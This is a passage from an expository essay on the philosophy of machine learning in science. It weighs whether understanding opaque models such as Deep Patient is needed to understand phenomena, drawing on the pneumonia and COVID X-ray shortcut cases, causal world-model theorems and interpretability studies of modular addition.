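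Accurate prediction is the most obvious thing a model might need to help us understand a phenomenon. If that is enough, Sullivan is right that we don't need to understand the model, because many poorly understood networks predict well. But a tide table can be correct to the minute without explaining the moon's role in causing tides. Räz and Beisbart think a model must reproduce a phenomenon accurately to help explain it, but they deny that accuracy is sufficient.

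Another candidate is a how-possibly explanation. Räz and Beisbart doubt that knowing a possible mechanism amounts to much explanatory understanding, and that Deep Patient even provides one, since it shows only that a kind of prediction is possible. Sullivan's thesis is less secure on this reading, because a researcher who wanted to get a possible cause of schizophrenia out of Deep Patient would need to understand something about the model, at least which entries in a record its scores depend on.

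A model can also serve as a heuristic, by pointing researchers towards something worth investigating. The thesis clearly holds for this use, since a researcher can follow up a hint from a network without knowing how the network works. But the thesis then claims little, because even an inaccurate model can be a useful source of hints. Räz and Beisbart add that networks can give people some objectual understanding, for example by establishing correlations, and they find the thesis much more plausible for that kind of understanding.

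Räz and Beisbart reject Sullivan's view for explanatory understanding, which they think requires something close to a how-actually explanation. On their view, scientists must know how and why a model reproduces the phenomenon, because otherwise its success might rest on features that have nothing to do with the explanation. Sullivan agrees that Deep Patient by itself does not explain why anyone gets a disease, but she thinks outside evidence could fill that gap even if the network remained opaque. Räz and Beisbart think scientists would have to understand the network too, so the disagreement is about more than the definition of explanatory understanding. They give two reasons, one from the theory of machine learning and one from a hospital study.

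### Networks that can memorise noise

In 2017 Zhang and colleagues took several standard collections of labelled images and shuffled the labels at random, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "truck". Networks trained on these collections still learned to give the assigned labels, but they did badly on new images because the shuffled labels had no pattern that would carry over. Networks trained on the original labels did well on new images, so they had done more than memorise their examples, even though they were able to memorise them.

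Zhang and colleagues argued that existing theory couldn't account for the difference. A simple version of the problem needs only one formula. Let *n* be the number of training examples and |*H*| the number of different functions that a network can represent with weights stored to a fixed precision. If the training examples and the new cases come independently from the same source, then with probability at least 1 − δ every one of those functions satisfies

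error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √[(ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*]

The last term is small when the network can represent few functions and is trained on many examples. But with ten possible labels, there are 10ⁿ ways to label *n* images. If a network can fit all of these labellings, |*H*| is at least 10ⁿ, and the last term is at least √(ln 10 / 2), or about 1.07. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the formula puts no useful limit on the error, even for the network trained on the sensible labels.

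One remedy is to weight the functions instead of counting them. Before training, the theorist assigns the functions shares that sum to 1, with larger shares for simpler functions. The theorist then replaces ln |*H*| with ln(1/*p*), where *p* is the share of the function that training found. This gives a useful guarantee for a network that has found a simple pattern but not for one that has memorised noise. It shows how the two results can both be true, but doesn't explain why training tends to find the simple pattern when there is one. In a 2021 update, Zhang and colleagues reported significant progress but still no full mathematical account. Berner and colleagues wrote in the same year that most of what theorists had learned applied to simplified models.

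Räz and Beisbart conclude that if nobody knows why networks predict well, at least some networks predict well for the wrong reasons. This doesn't follow, because not knowing why a network predicts well isn't evidence that it does so for the wrong reasons. Some networks may do so, but nobody can yet say which.

They also hope that better theory would help. They argue that a network proven to perform well even in the worst case probably wouldn't rely on spurious correlations. Whether this is right depends on which cases the proof covers. The formula above applies to new cases from the same source as the old ones, and a misleading correlation can hold throughout that source, as it did in their own example.

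### The pneumonia patients

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, hoping hospitals could use the predictions to decide whom to admit. Neural networks were the most accurate. The researchers had also trained a less accurate system that learned readable rules, and one rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients.

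The rule was true of the data. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017), a talk by one of the researchers, explains why. Doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia very high risk, so they treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. Asthmatics also tended to seek help sooner. Treatment brought their death rate below everyone else's. If a hospital had used the predictions to decide whom to send home, it might have withheld the care that had made asthmatics look safe. The group decided that the neural networks were too risky to use on patients and instead chose logistic regression, a weighted sum whose weights anyone can read.

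Nobody had found the asthma pattern in the neural network, but Caruana reasoned that if the rule-based system had learned it, the network probably had too. He also worried that the network might have learned other bad patterns that did not appear in the rules.

Evidence for this worry came about twenty years later, when Caruana and other colleagues fitted a model to a set of 14,199 pneumonia patients. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) describes it as a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions. If *p* is the predicted probability of death, such a model has the form

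ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *c* + Σ *s*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *s*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Each *s*ᵢ is a curve that shows how one input raises or lowers the risk, and each *s*ᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of inputs. A doctor can look at the curves one by one. The curve for asthma lowered the predicted risk, as the old rule had. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract about the project, reports that the curves for chest pain and heart disease did too. The researchers hadn't known about these two patterns in the 1990s because the rule-based system had learned no rules about either condition. They came to believe that the neural network had learned the same patterns.

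Both sides in the philosophical dispute say that a neural network had learned the asthma pattern. That is likely, but it is an inference from two other models.

The case is also an odd example of a spurious correlation. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) argues that the model estimated the chance that a patient would die given the usual hospital care, whereas a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know the chance of death without that care. The paper credits the 2015 study with showing the value of interpretable models, but criticises the researchers for changing the asthma term by hand instead of questioning whether the model suited the decision.

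If this diagnosis is right, the missing knowledge was about hospitals, and a better theory of generalisation wouldn't have helped. The asthma pattern would have held for any number of new patients, as long as hospitals kept treating them the same way.

### Ignorance of the model or ignorance of the link?

Räz and Beisbart consider the objection that the pneumonia case supports Sullivan, since the model was accurate and people didn't know how its predictions were connected with the danger to untreated patients, which sounds like link uncertainty. They reply that researchers don't know which features a network picks up or how it combines them, and that this is ignorance of how the network behaves for any input, from any dataset. They also argue that nobody can cleanly separate the two kinds of ignorance. Someone who reduces link uncertainty will typically learn something about the model, and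 someone who understands the model better can combine that knowledge with what they know about the world to reduce link uncertainty.

The history of the pneumonia study partly supports their view. To see the danger, someone had to know a fact about the model, that it gave asthmatics low scores, and a fact about the world, that hospitals gave them extra care. A doctor who knew about the care could in principle have predicted the scores without looking at any model. But the researchers had to see the curves before they noticed the problem with chest pain and heart disease and knew what to ask about the world.

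However, they needed to know fairly little. The curves show how the predicted risk changes with each input. One can learn something similar about a neural network without examining its internals, by comparing its scores for the same record with and without asthma, much as LIME does.

The melanoma network shows why evidence about the phenomenon alone can't establish a link. Suppose dermatologists are more likely to photograph a mole next to a ruler if they suspect cancer. The network might then learn to respond to rulers. The evidence connecting irregular moles with melanoma would still be sound, but it would no longer support the network's scores. So when Sullivan says that link uncertainty is low in this case, she is assuming that the network responds to the moles. A researcher could check that by cropping out the rulers and seeing whether the network did as well as before. This would again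 be a way of learning about the model, though it wouldn't require examining its internal workings.

Sullivan's later reply to Shech and Tamir (2023) moves some way towards this position. In *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context*, they argue that she runs two kinds of detail together. Some details of a model, like the colour of the ink on a map, never matter to what it represents. Others, like the connections between stations on a subway map, can be irrelevant for a particular purpose, but nobody can dismiss them in advance as mere implementation. Shech and Tamir put the details of how a network approximates a function in this second category. They also argue that studying a network's hidden layers directly can improve understanding of the phenomenon, which shows that such study is useful, though not that it is necessary.

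Sullivan denies that there are two kinds of detail. Whether a detail is relevant depends on what one wants to understand. The choice of programming language doesn't matter to someone studying segregation, but it may matter a great deal to someone studying why programs go wrong in use. She grants that it often matters which features a network relies on, because this helps determine how to reduce link uncertainty, and she describes the central question as which aspects of a model people need to know about to reduce it. She still thinks the answer lies mostly outside the model, in comparisons with other models and in evidence about the world.

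The two sides therefore disagree less than they seemed to. Both think that scientists often need to know which features a network uses. Räz and Beisbart call this understanding the model, and Sullivan treats it as part of establishing the link. They still disagree about whether scientists already know enough about their networks, but that surely varies from one network to another. Scientists may know enough about a digit reader to trust it with postcodes, but they don't know enough about Deep Patient to say what its scores for schizophrenia depend on, so the thesis that they never need to understand their networks better than they do now is too general to be true.

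### Toy models and phenomenological models

Shech and Tamir think "link uncertainty" is ambiguous. It can mean that evidence connecting a model with the world is missing, or that the evidence exists but the model represents the wrong thing. Sullivan accepts the distinction and applies it to the pneumonia case, in which the connection between asthma and survival was real but the model and data didn't represent what the doctors cared about.

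Sullivan is less happy with Shech and Tamir's view of what people understand when they use these models. They propose that people understand the relationships between features in the data, and shouldn't expect the models to explain the causes behind those relationships. Sullivan answers that scientists use relationships in data as a means to something else. On her account, they draw a hypothesis about the phenomenon from the model and test it through further research, and the model and the research together provide the understanding.

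Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks this still expects too much of the models. She criticises an analogy that Sullivan develops at length in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, between machine-learning models and highly idealised toy models such as Schelling's. Jensen argues that machine-learning models are grounded in evidence from the start, but that scientists don't know the causal mechanisms behind the dependencies the models find. She calls this mechanism uncertainty.

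Schelling's model and Deep Patient seem to be opposites, since Schelling had a mechanism with little evidence for it, while Deep Patient had plenty of evidence for its patterns but no mechanism to explain them.

Jensen prefers to compare machine-learning models with phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without deriving it from anything deeper. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024) make the same comparison in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, but to show that people who build machine-learning models mostly don't draw on the theories of the science concerned. A good example of a phenomenological model comes from astrophysics, where physicists use simple formulas to describe how the density of a dark matter halo falls with distance from its centre. They often fit the formulas' parameters to simulations. Gambhir and colleagues note that physicists understand how each parameter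 changes the curve but can't explain why the curves have that shape.

If Jensen is right, Sullivan has misidentified what is missing, and Räz and Beisbart's remedy may not supply it either, because a scientist who thoroughly understood Deep Patient might find only a more detailed list of dependencies. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, gives a reason to expect this. When a model learns from many indirect measurements, as Deep Patient does, many incompatible mechanisms would produce essentially the same relationships in the data. A scientist then needs new evidence about the mechanism, whether or not anyone understands the network.

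### When a network imitates a known simulation

Gambhir and colleagues appear to side with Räz and Beisbart, since by their definitions a model can't be explainable without being partly interpretable. They also conjecture that any model with scientific or predictive value must be at least partly explainable or interpretable. But they count a wide range of things as interpretation, including feeding a network inputs with different amounts of noise and watching how it responds. They call AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, extremely difficult to interpret, but they can still relate it to biology because they know one idea behind its design, which is that parts of a protein that sit close together tend to have correlated histories of mutation. By this standard Sullivan's networks are partly interpretable too, since the builders know how they trained the networks and can test how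 the networks respond. Gambhir and colleagues' claim is therefore compatible with Sullivan's.

They also describe a use of networks for which her factorial example is a good guide. Some physics simulations are so slow that researchers train a network to imitate them. The simulation already contains the physics, so the network only has to produce nearly the same numbers faster. Gambhir and colleagues think that such a network needs little interpretability, as long as physicists compare it with the simulation under a range of conditions and find out where it fails. A physicist can check a doubtful output by running the simulation. Deep Patient doesn't imitate a simulation, so a doctor who doubts one of its scores can only examine the patient or wait to see whether the disease develops.

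## If we fully understood an accurate model, would we understand the phenomenon?

Oh and Jin argue that even if researchers traced every calculation in Deep Patient, and its predictions were right for every patient, they still wouldn't know why people develop schizophrenia. On Oh and Jin's view, making the model more accurate or its explanation more faithful could never provide that knowledge.

A claim about why people fall ill concerns the structure of the phenomenon *f*. Neither reliability nor faithfulness involves that structure, because reliability depends only on the outcomes of *f*, and faithfulness only on the model *h* and its explanation. To conclude that the disease works through whatever the model relies on, we also need the premise that *h* and *f* share a structure. Even a complete diagram of the network's circuits wouldn't establish that premise. We would learn more from it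 than from a list of important inputs, but only about the network.

Oh and Jin defend this with three cases, and the model agrees with the phenomenon more widely in each case than in the one before.

### Letters on chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way to find out what they learn. The 408 images of infected patients came from websites and the figures of scientific papers, while the 112,120 images of uninfected patients came from one American hospital. Any systematic difference between the sources therefore also separated infected from uninfected patients.

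The networks did well on new images from the same sources. On images from hospitals around Valencia, in Spain, they lost half their predictive performance. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the original collection, even though the Spanish images of infected and uninfected patients came from the same region. Simpler models had the same problem. The drop on the Spanish images remained when the researchers counted a patient as infected only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in the image. They checked this because images in scientific papers might show unusually obvious disease, which would make the Spanish test harder.

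Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, the outline of the heart, and the letters that radiographers add to mark left or right. To test whether the letters mattered, the researchers swapped the patches containing them between an image of an infected patient and an image of an uninfected one. They measured the change in the log odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the network's probability of COVID-19. The log odds fell by 5.63 for the infected patient and rose by 13.85 for the uninfected one, so the odds the network gave for the uninfected patient having COVID-19 became about a million times higher. As a control, the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. The reported *p*-values imply that none of these swaps lowered the infected patient's log odds by more than swapping the letters had, and that only four raised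 the uninfected patient's by more.

The networks could have learned real signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained another pair of networks to redraw images of uninfected patients to look like those of infected patients, and the reverse. These networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added and removed letters in the images.

Oh and Jin point out that a saliency map highlights a letter on an image in the same way as a cloudy lung. Only someone who knows what radiologists look for, and where the images came from, can tell that the letter is irrelevant to the disease. But this case alone doesn't show that reliability and faithfulness are insufficient for understanding the phenomenon, because the networks weren't reliable outside the hospitals whose images they were trained on.

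### A misleading clue that never fails

The second case does not have this weakness. Infected patients' shoulders tended to appear at the top edge of the image. When DeGrave and colleagues edited an uninfected patient's image to move the shoulders there, the predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 6.57. Unlike the letters, this difference in positioning was similar in the Spanish images, so a network could have relied on it and still done well in Spain. The networks had already lost half of their performance in the new hospitals, and some of the rest could come from clues like this one, so DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the original performance reflected signs of COVID-19.

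Oh and Jin ask what would happen if patients' positioning were perfectly correlated with their diagnosis in every population that anyone could test. A network that responded to diseased lungs and one that responded to raised shoulders would then make the same predictions on all the available data, so their accuracy scores would be identical. Testing at more hospitals would expose a clue like this only if it failed at one of them. An image of a COVID-19 patient who sat or stood as uninfected patients usually do could show which clue a network used, but no such patient would turn up by chance. Researchers would have to edit signs of disease into an image without moving the shoulders, or look for a ward where staff position everyone identically. Either approach would require some prior knowledge of the disease or of hospitals.

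No accuracy test could distinguish the two networks, but a faithful explanation would, because it would show that one uses the lungs and the other uses the shoulders. It wouldn't show which feature belongs to the disease. Doctors can tell with COVID-19 because they already know that it damages lungs and doesn't lift shoulders. But a psychiatrist who learned that two features of a medical record both predicted schizophrenia everywhere might not know which of them, if either, was part of the illness.

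### Two perfect models of a lamp

In the third case, the model is right for every possible input and relies on no misleading clue. Oh and Jin argue that a gap remains between understanding the model and understanding the phenomenon, because two perfect models can work differently, so at most one of them works as the phenomenon does.

For example, the two networks described earlier for the staircase lamp are both correct for all four positions of the switches. One counts the raised switches and cancels the count when both are up. The other adds two hidden units, max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁).

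Electricians often connect such switches with two wires, A and B. The first switch touches A when it is up and B when it is down, and the second does the reverse. Current reaches the lamp only if both switches touch the same wire, so it flows through A when only the first switch is up and through B when only the second is. No part of this wiring counts how many switches are up. The hidden units of the adding network match the wiring exactly, because one equals 1 when A carries current and the other equals 1 when B does.

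Suppose two people who have never seen the wiring each have one of the networks. Each network's predictions have all been correct, and each person has a perfect account of how their network works. Each concludes that the lamp works the same way as their network. One of them is right, but the other has equally good evidence of the same kinds. Oh and Jin therefore say that the first person was lucky, and that a belief that is true by luck isn't knowledge. Either person could find out how the lamp works by opening the wall.

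### Candidate explanations

Oh and Jin therefore reject the inference from "the model relies on this feature" to the how-actually explanation "the phenomenon works through this feature". They do accept treating the feature as a hypothesis about the phenomenon, provided the hypothesis fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from systems whose structure scientists already know, or can be tested. The last condition is easy to meet. For example, the hypothesis that the wall contains a counter meets it, since anyone with a screwdriver can check. The conditions therefore exclude few hypotheses. The harder task is confirming one, which Oh and Jin leave for later work.

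Sullivan questions whether we should require a model to resemble its target. She argues that a model can be informative about something it doesn't resemble, as long as we have a rule for translating facts about the model into claims about the target. Someone who knows that a photograph has inverted colours can learn as much from it as from an ordinary one. Similarly, we can translate "these actors always end up segregated" in Schelling's model into "cities whose residents have such preferences are prone to segregation". For a network that detects melanoma, "these differences in pigment raised the score" might become "such differences may be signs of melanoma".

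Oh and Jin regard this as a concession, because the translation rule comes from outside the model. Someone looking at the photograph knows how it was made, but nobody has a comparable rule for Deep Patient's 500 numbers, and Sullivan allows that the right rule may be unknown for some models. Both sides seem partly right in the lamp example. The counting network yields true claims about which switch positions light the lamp, although it doesn't resemble the wiring. But no translation rule could extract true claims about the wires from it unless the translator already knew about them.

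The philosopher Juan Durán separates justification from transparency more sharply. Under the "computational reliabilism" he sets out in *Beyond Transparency* (2026), a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable system produced it, meaning one whose outputs are true most of the time. The person doesn't need to know how the algorithm works. Evidence of reliability comes from the algorithm's technical performance, the practices of the scientists who build and use it, and the social processes by which a research community comes to trust it.

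Durán doesn't think a high accuracy score is enough to make a system reliable in his sense. In 2016 Wu and Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs and reported that it could tell people convicted of or wanted for crimes from other people with about 95% accuracy. Durán denies that this makes the network reliable, and adds that researchers can manufacture high accuracy through their choice of data and settings. He also notes that Ptolemy predicted the planets' positions well although he badly misconceived their motion.

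If Durán is right, a doctor could be justified in believing a risk score from a network that nobody understands. Oh and Jin agree, but only about predictions. The score could justify the doctor's belief that a patient will probably develop schizophrenia, but not a belief about what causes it.

The limit is less strict than it sounds, because some algorithms have outputs that describe structure. A program might, for example, take measurements from light switches and return wiring diagrams. If electricians had opened thousands of walls and nearly always found the diagrams correct, they would have good reason to believe the next one, regardless of how the program worked. Oh and Jin could reply that the knowledge of structure came from the opened walls, but the program's reliability would still support a claim about structure, because structure was among the outcomes the electricians had checked.

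### Models that stay accurate under intervention

A harder objection is that the two networks seemed equally good only because nobody had touched anything except the switches. If someone cuts wire A, the lamp lights only when the first switch is down and the second is up. The adding network can predict this if its user sets the matching hidden unit to zero, but no part of the counting network corresponds to a wire. A model that predicted correctly whichever wire someone cut would have to contain information about the wires, since the outcomes would depend on them.

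*Math for AI safety* (2026) makes a similar point with a thermostat, which moves the temperature toward its target only while the mechanisms around it stay fixed. An agent would need to keep track of what each mechanism does to still succeed after people rewired them.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a theorem of this kind. They describe an environment as a set of variables *V*₁, …, *V*ₙ, with arrows running to each variable from its direct causes. The probability of any combination of values is a product with one factor per variable:

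P(*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ) = ∏ P(*v*ᵢ | direct causes of *V*ᵢ)

An intervention changes the factor for the variable interfered with and leaves the other factors unchanged. An agent, either a person or a machine, observes some of the variables, learns which intervention took place, and makes a decision. A utility function then scores the decision. The agent's regret, δ, is how far its average score falls below the best possible average.

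The theorem has demanding assumptions. The decision must not affect the variables that determine its score, which is true of a diagnosis but not of a treatment. The best decision must depend on what the environment is like. The agent must do well after every "local" intervention on any variable, such as fixing its value or shifting it by a set amount, and after every random mixture of such interventions. Whoever studies the agent must know the utility function. If these assumptions hold and the regret is zero, the agent's decisions alone are enough to reconstruct every arrow and every probability among the variables that influence the score. If the regret is small, the errors in the probabilities are at most roughly proportional to it, and the weakest arrows may be missing. The only exceptions are finely balanced environments, such as one in which a variable changes the spread of the scores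 without changing their average.

An invented example shows how decisions can reveal causes. A doctor must decide whether to give everyone in a ward a drug that helps patients with inflamed lungs and does equal harm to the rest. The best policy is to give it when more than half of the patients have inflamed lungs. An experimenter first removes an infection from the ward, then inflames the lungs of a randomly chosen fraction *q* of the patients, and tells the doctor about both changes. If *r* is the rate of inflammation without the infection, the new rate is *q* + (1 − *q*)*r*. Suppose the doctor starts giving the drug when *q* reaches 3/8. Then 3/8 + (5/8)*r* = 1/2, so *r* is 1/5. Next, the experimenter infects everybody and clears the lungs of a random fraction *q*. If *s* is the rate with the infection, clearing lungs lowers it to (1 − *q*)*s*. Suppose the doctor stops giving the drug at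 *q* = 3/8. Then (5/8)*s* = 1/2, so *s* is 4/5. The experimenter has learned from the doctor's choices that infection raises the chance of inflammation from 1/5 to 4/5.

Later work relaxes or replaces some of these assumptions. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) with extending the theorem to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that pursues goals instead of one that copes with interventions. Their environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent can pursue goals with up to *n* stages, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. From its choices, one can then estimate the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to another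 given state, with an error of at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

For example, if *P* is 1/2, *n* is 51 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is concerned only with the immediate result of its next action, we may be unable to learn anything about these probabilities from its choices, even if they are perfect.

These theorems refute any version of Oh and Jin's argument that says reliability never depends on structure. An accuracy test that includes interventions on a phenomenon's inner variables does depend on the phenomenon's causal structure. Richens and Everitt conclude that people could always extract an interpretable causal model from a sufficiently capable and robust controller, even if nobody had understood the system it controlled.

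### Structure built in by the modeller

Oh and Jin don't discuss these theorems, but they reply to a related objection. A modeller can restrict a network so that it can only represent structures of a certain kind. For the lamp, the modeller could require each hidden unit to be active only when one particular switch is up and the other is down. Any accurate network that training produced would then match the wiring, so a faithful explanation of the network would also describe the wiring. Oh and Jin reply that the modeller supplied this structure rather than discovering it. The restriction was a claim about the phenomenon that the modeller made before training began.

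They add that a restriction works only down to the level of detail at which the modeller states it. It may fix the parts of the computation and how they connect, but not how each part does its job, so the network and the phenomenon can still differ at that lower level while behaving the same. If the modeller specified every detail, training would have nothing left to determine.

*Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) is more positive about built-in structure. It argues that ordinary deep networks don't meet the conditions for representing a target scientifically, but restrictions motivated by theory can help a network meet them. Oh and Jin could accept this, since the scientist supplies the theory.

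The contrast between supplying and discovering is too sharp, though. Suppose a physicist assumes that the gravitational force between two bodies is proportional to 1/*r*ᵏ, where *r* is the distance between them, and uses data to find *k*. The result is very close to 2. The physicist supplied the form of the law, but the 2 came from the data, and the assumed form makes it a fact about gravity and not just about the model. If no value of *k* had fitted, the data would have counted against the assumption. A restriction can therefore allow discoveries that an unrestricted network wouldn't, provided the restriction is right.

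Part of the reply also applies to the objection from interventions. Richens and Everitt's theorem starts from a list of variables that includes all their common causes, and it assumes that people know what counts as intervening on each one. Somebody has to supply these claims about the phenomenon. The point about levels of detail applies too. The experimenter in the ward learned that infection causes inflammation but nothing about the steps in between. To learn about those, someone would have to add them to the list and intervene on them. But nobody supplied the arrows or the probabilities, because these depend on how the world responds to interventions.

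Oh and Jin could give a better answer, that most of the information about causal structure comes from the interventions. To verify that an agent has low regret under every intervention, researchers would need to know how well each decision would score under each one. They could use that knowledge to work out the best decisions themselves, and by the theorem, the best decisions determine the causal structure. Researchers who had fully checked the theorem's main condition would therefore not need the agent. In practice, they would check some interventions and trust the agent on the rest. They could then learn something new from the agent, but only to the extent that their trust was justified.

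Most accurate models in science fall far short of the condition. Richens and Everitt stress that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined. If the data show only that two things occur together, they are usually as consistent with the first causing the second as with the second causing the first. Deep Patient learned from records of what happened to patients during ordinary care. Even if it correctly predicted what would happen to every future patient in ordinary care, the theorem would give no reason to think that it represented the causes of schizophrenia.

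### Does the argument also count against ordinary theories?

Scientists also judge their theories partly by how well they predict, and different theories can make the same predictions. If this keeps us from learning about a phenomenon's structure from an accurate network, it seems to keep us from learning about it from an accurate theory too.

The worry applies most clearly to Oh and Jin's point about luck. They say that evidence can't justify a true belief if someone could have the same evidence when the belief is false. This principle would rule out most evidence. A pregnancy test is occasionally positive for someone who isn't pregnant, but a positive result is still an excellent reason to believe that someone is pregnant, because false positives are rare. Likewise, how strongly a model's accuracy supports its structure depends on how often a model with the wrong structure would predict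 so well.

Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, give a way to think about this. The no miracles argument is that the predictive success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. Let *T* mean that a theory is roughly true and *S* that it is successful. Bayes's theorem gives

P(*T* | *S*) = P(*S* | *T*) P(*T*) / [P(*S* | *T*) P(*T*) + P(*S* | not *T*) P(not *T*)]

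Success is weak evidence that a theory is true if true theories are rare, so Rowbottom and colleagues use a version of the argument that estimates P(*T*) from how often theories in a field succeed. In their example, true theories succeed 90% of the time, false ones succeed 10% of the time, and 30% of theories in the field succeed. So 25% of the theories are true, and a successful theory has a 75% chance of being true.

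They argue that if this reasoning works for theories, it also works for systems such as AlphaFold 2, so the success of these systems would indicate that the systems represent their targets accurately. They don't claim that the reasoning works for either, and they note that a critic could use the parallel as an objection to the original argument.

The parallel is weakest at P(*S* | not *T*), which for a network is the chance that it succeeds with the wrong structure. A network with millions of adjustable parameters can reach the same predictions in many ways, so success with the wrong structure is less surprising. If 80% of networks with the wrong structure succeeded instead of 10%, and we still assumed that 25% of networks have the right structure and that 90% of those succeed, success would raise the chance that a network has the right structure only from 25% to about 27%. Oh and Jin are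 also asking about more than accurate representation. AlphaFold 2 might represent which parts of a protein lie close together without representing how the protein folds, just as a map can show where a river runs without showing why.

Hand-built theories usually have support besides their predictions. Doctors believe the standard account of sickle cell anaemia both because it predicts who will be in pain and because researchers have separately examined the mutation, the altered haemoglobin and the blocked vessels. Oh and Jin's argument does apply to theories, but that is no reason to reject it, because scientists have long had to provide the outside evidence it requires.

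The argument doesn't rule out that accuracy and a faithful explanation together may provide some evidence about the phenomenon's structure. How much they provide depends on how often accurate models have the wrong structure, which researchers can estimate only by comparing trained models with systems whose workings they already know.

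## Do accurate models work the way the world works?

Researchers have compared the workings of accurate models with what is known about arithmetic, planetary orbits and proteins. The results are mixed. In one experiment, the network that made better predictions of orbits had a worse representation of the forces behind them.

### Two ways to add hours

If a meeting starts at 9 o'clock and lasts 5 hours, it ends at 2 o'clock. This is addition modulo 12, in which the count returns to 0 after 11. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59 and found that networks with perfect scores on held-out sums used different algorithms.

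Each network turns a number into a list of values, which training adjusts. In many of the networks, these lists placed the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. On a 12-hour circle, for example, the number *t* is at an angle of 30° × *t*, and its coordinates are the cosine and sine of that angle. So 9 is at (0, −1) and 5 is at (−0.87, 0.50).

The Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had found in an earlier network, adds the two angles. It does so by multiplying coordinates:

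first coordinate = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.50 = 0.50

second coordinate = 0 × 0.50 + (−1) × (−0.87) = 0.87

The point (0.50, 0.87) is at 60°, which is where 2 is, so the answer is 2.

The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which here is (−0.43, −0.25). This lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre at 30° to the horizontal. The midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 2, such as 7 and 7 or 0 and 2, lies on the same line. So the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is nearest to, or which slice of the pizza it is in. A simple version does this with absolute values:

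first coordinate = |−0.43| − |−0.25| = 0.18

second coordinate = (|−0.43 − 0.25| − |−0.43 + 0.25|) / √2 = 0.35

The point (0.18, 0.35) is at about 63°, closer to 2 than to any other number, so the answer is again 2.

The Pizza algorithm can't distinguish between the sums of different pairs of opposite numbers, because the midpoint of every such pair is the centre of the circle. The pair 10 and 4 has the same midpoint as 11 and 5, although the first pair adds up to 2 and the second to 4. More generally, the algorithm's score for the correct answer falls as the two numbers move apart. In the example it is 0.80 for 7 + 7 but only 0.40 for 9 + 5, whereas the Clock algorithm gives both a score of 1. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. The networks compensate by using several circles on which different pairs are nearly opposite.

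Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the algorithms apart. In one network, the scores for correct answers depended on the distance between the two numbers. When the researchers removed all but one circle, the network's accuracy dropped to 32.8% overall and to zero for pairs at certain distances. The Pizza formula then accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. In a second network, the scores did not depend on distance, as expected from the Clock algorithm.

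The second network had an ordinary attention mechanism, which lets a transformer multiply one input by another. The researchers had disabled this mechanism in the first network. They could make training favour one algorithm or the other by adjusting how much attention a network had. Many networks used neither algorithm. By the researchers' strict measure, only about a third of the one-layer networks placed the numbers on a circle, and between 6% and 12% of networks with two to four layers did.

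These runs come close to measuring how often equally accurate networks differ in structure, though the percentages depend on which settings the researchers tried. If the phenomenon is arithmetic, it is strange to ask whether any of the networks has the right structure, since a sum has no mechanism. The question makes sense for a real clock, because its hour hand gets from 9 to 2 by turning another 150°. This resembles the Clock algorithm, and no part of a clock computes a midpoint.

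The two algorithms also look more alike when described more abstractly. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both are versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 2 is the only number below 12 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and when divided by 4. Since 59 is prime, the networks can't use exact remainders. Instead, one group of units raises the scores of answers roughly four apart, other groups do the same at other spacings, and the correct answer scores highest overall. At this level of description, Clock and Pizza networks do the same thing.

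### Orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' positions very accurately in the seventeenth century by describing their orbits as ellipses, but he couldn't explain why the orbits had that shape. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force:

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them, and *G* is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits has gone beyond Kepler's description of orbits and learned Newton's law of gravitation.

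They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, recorded the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new solar systems its *R*² was above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

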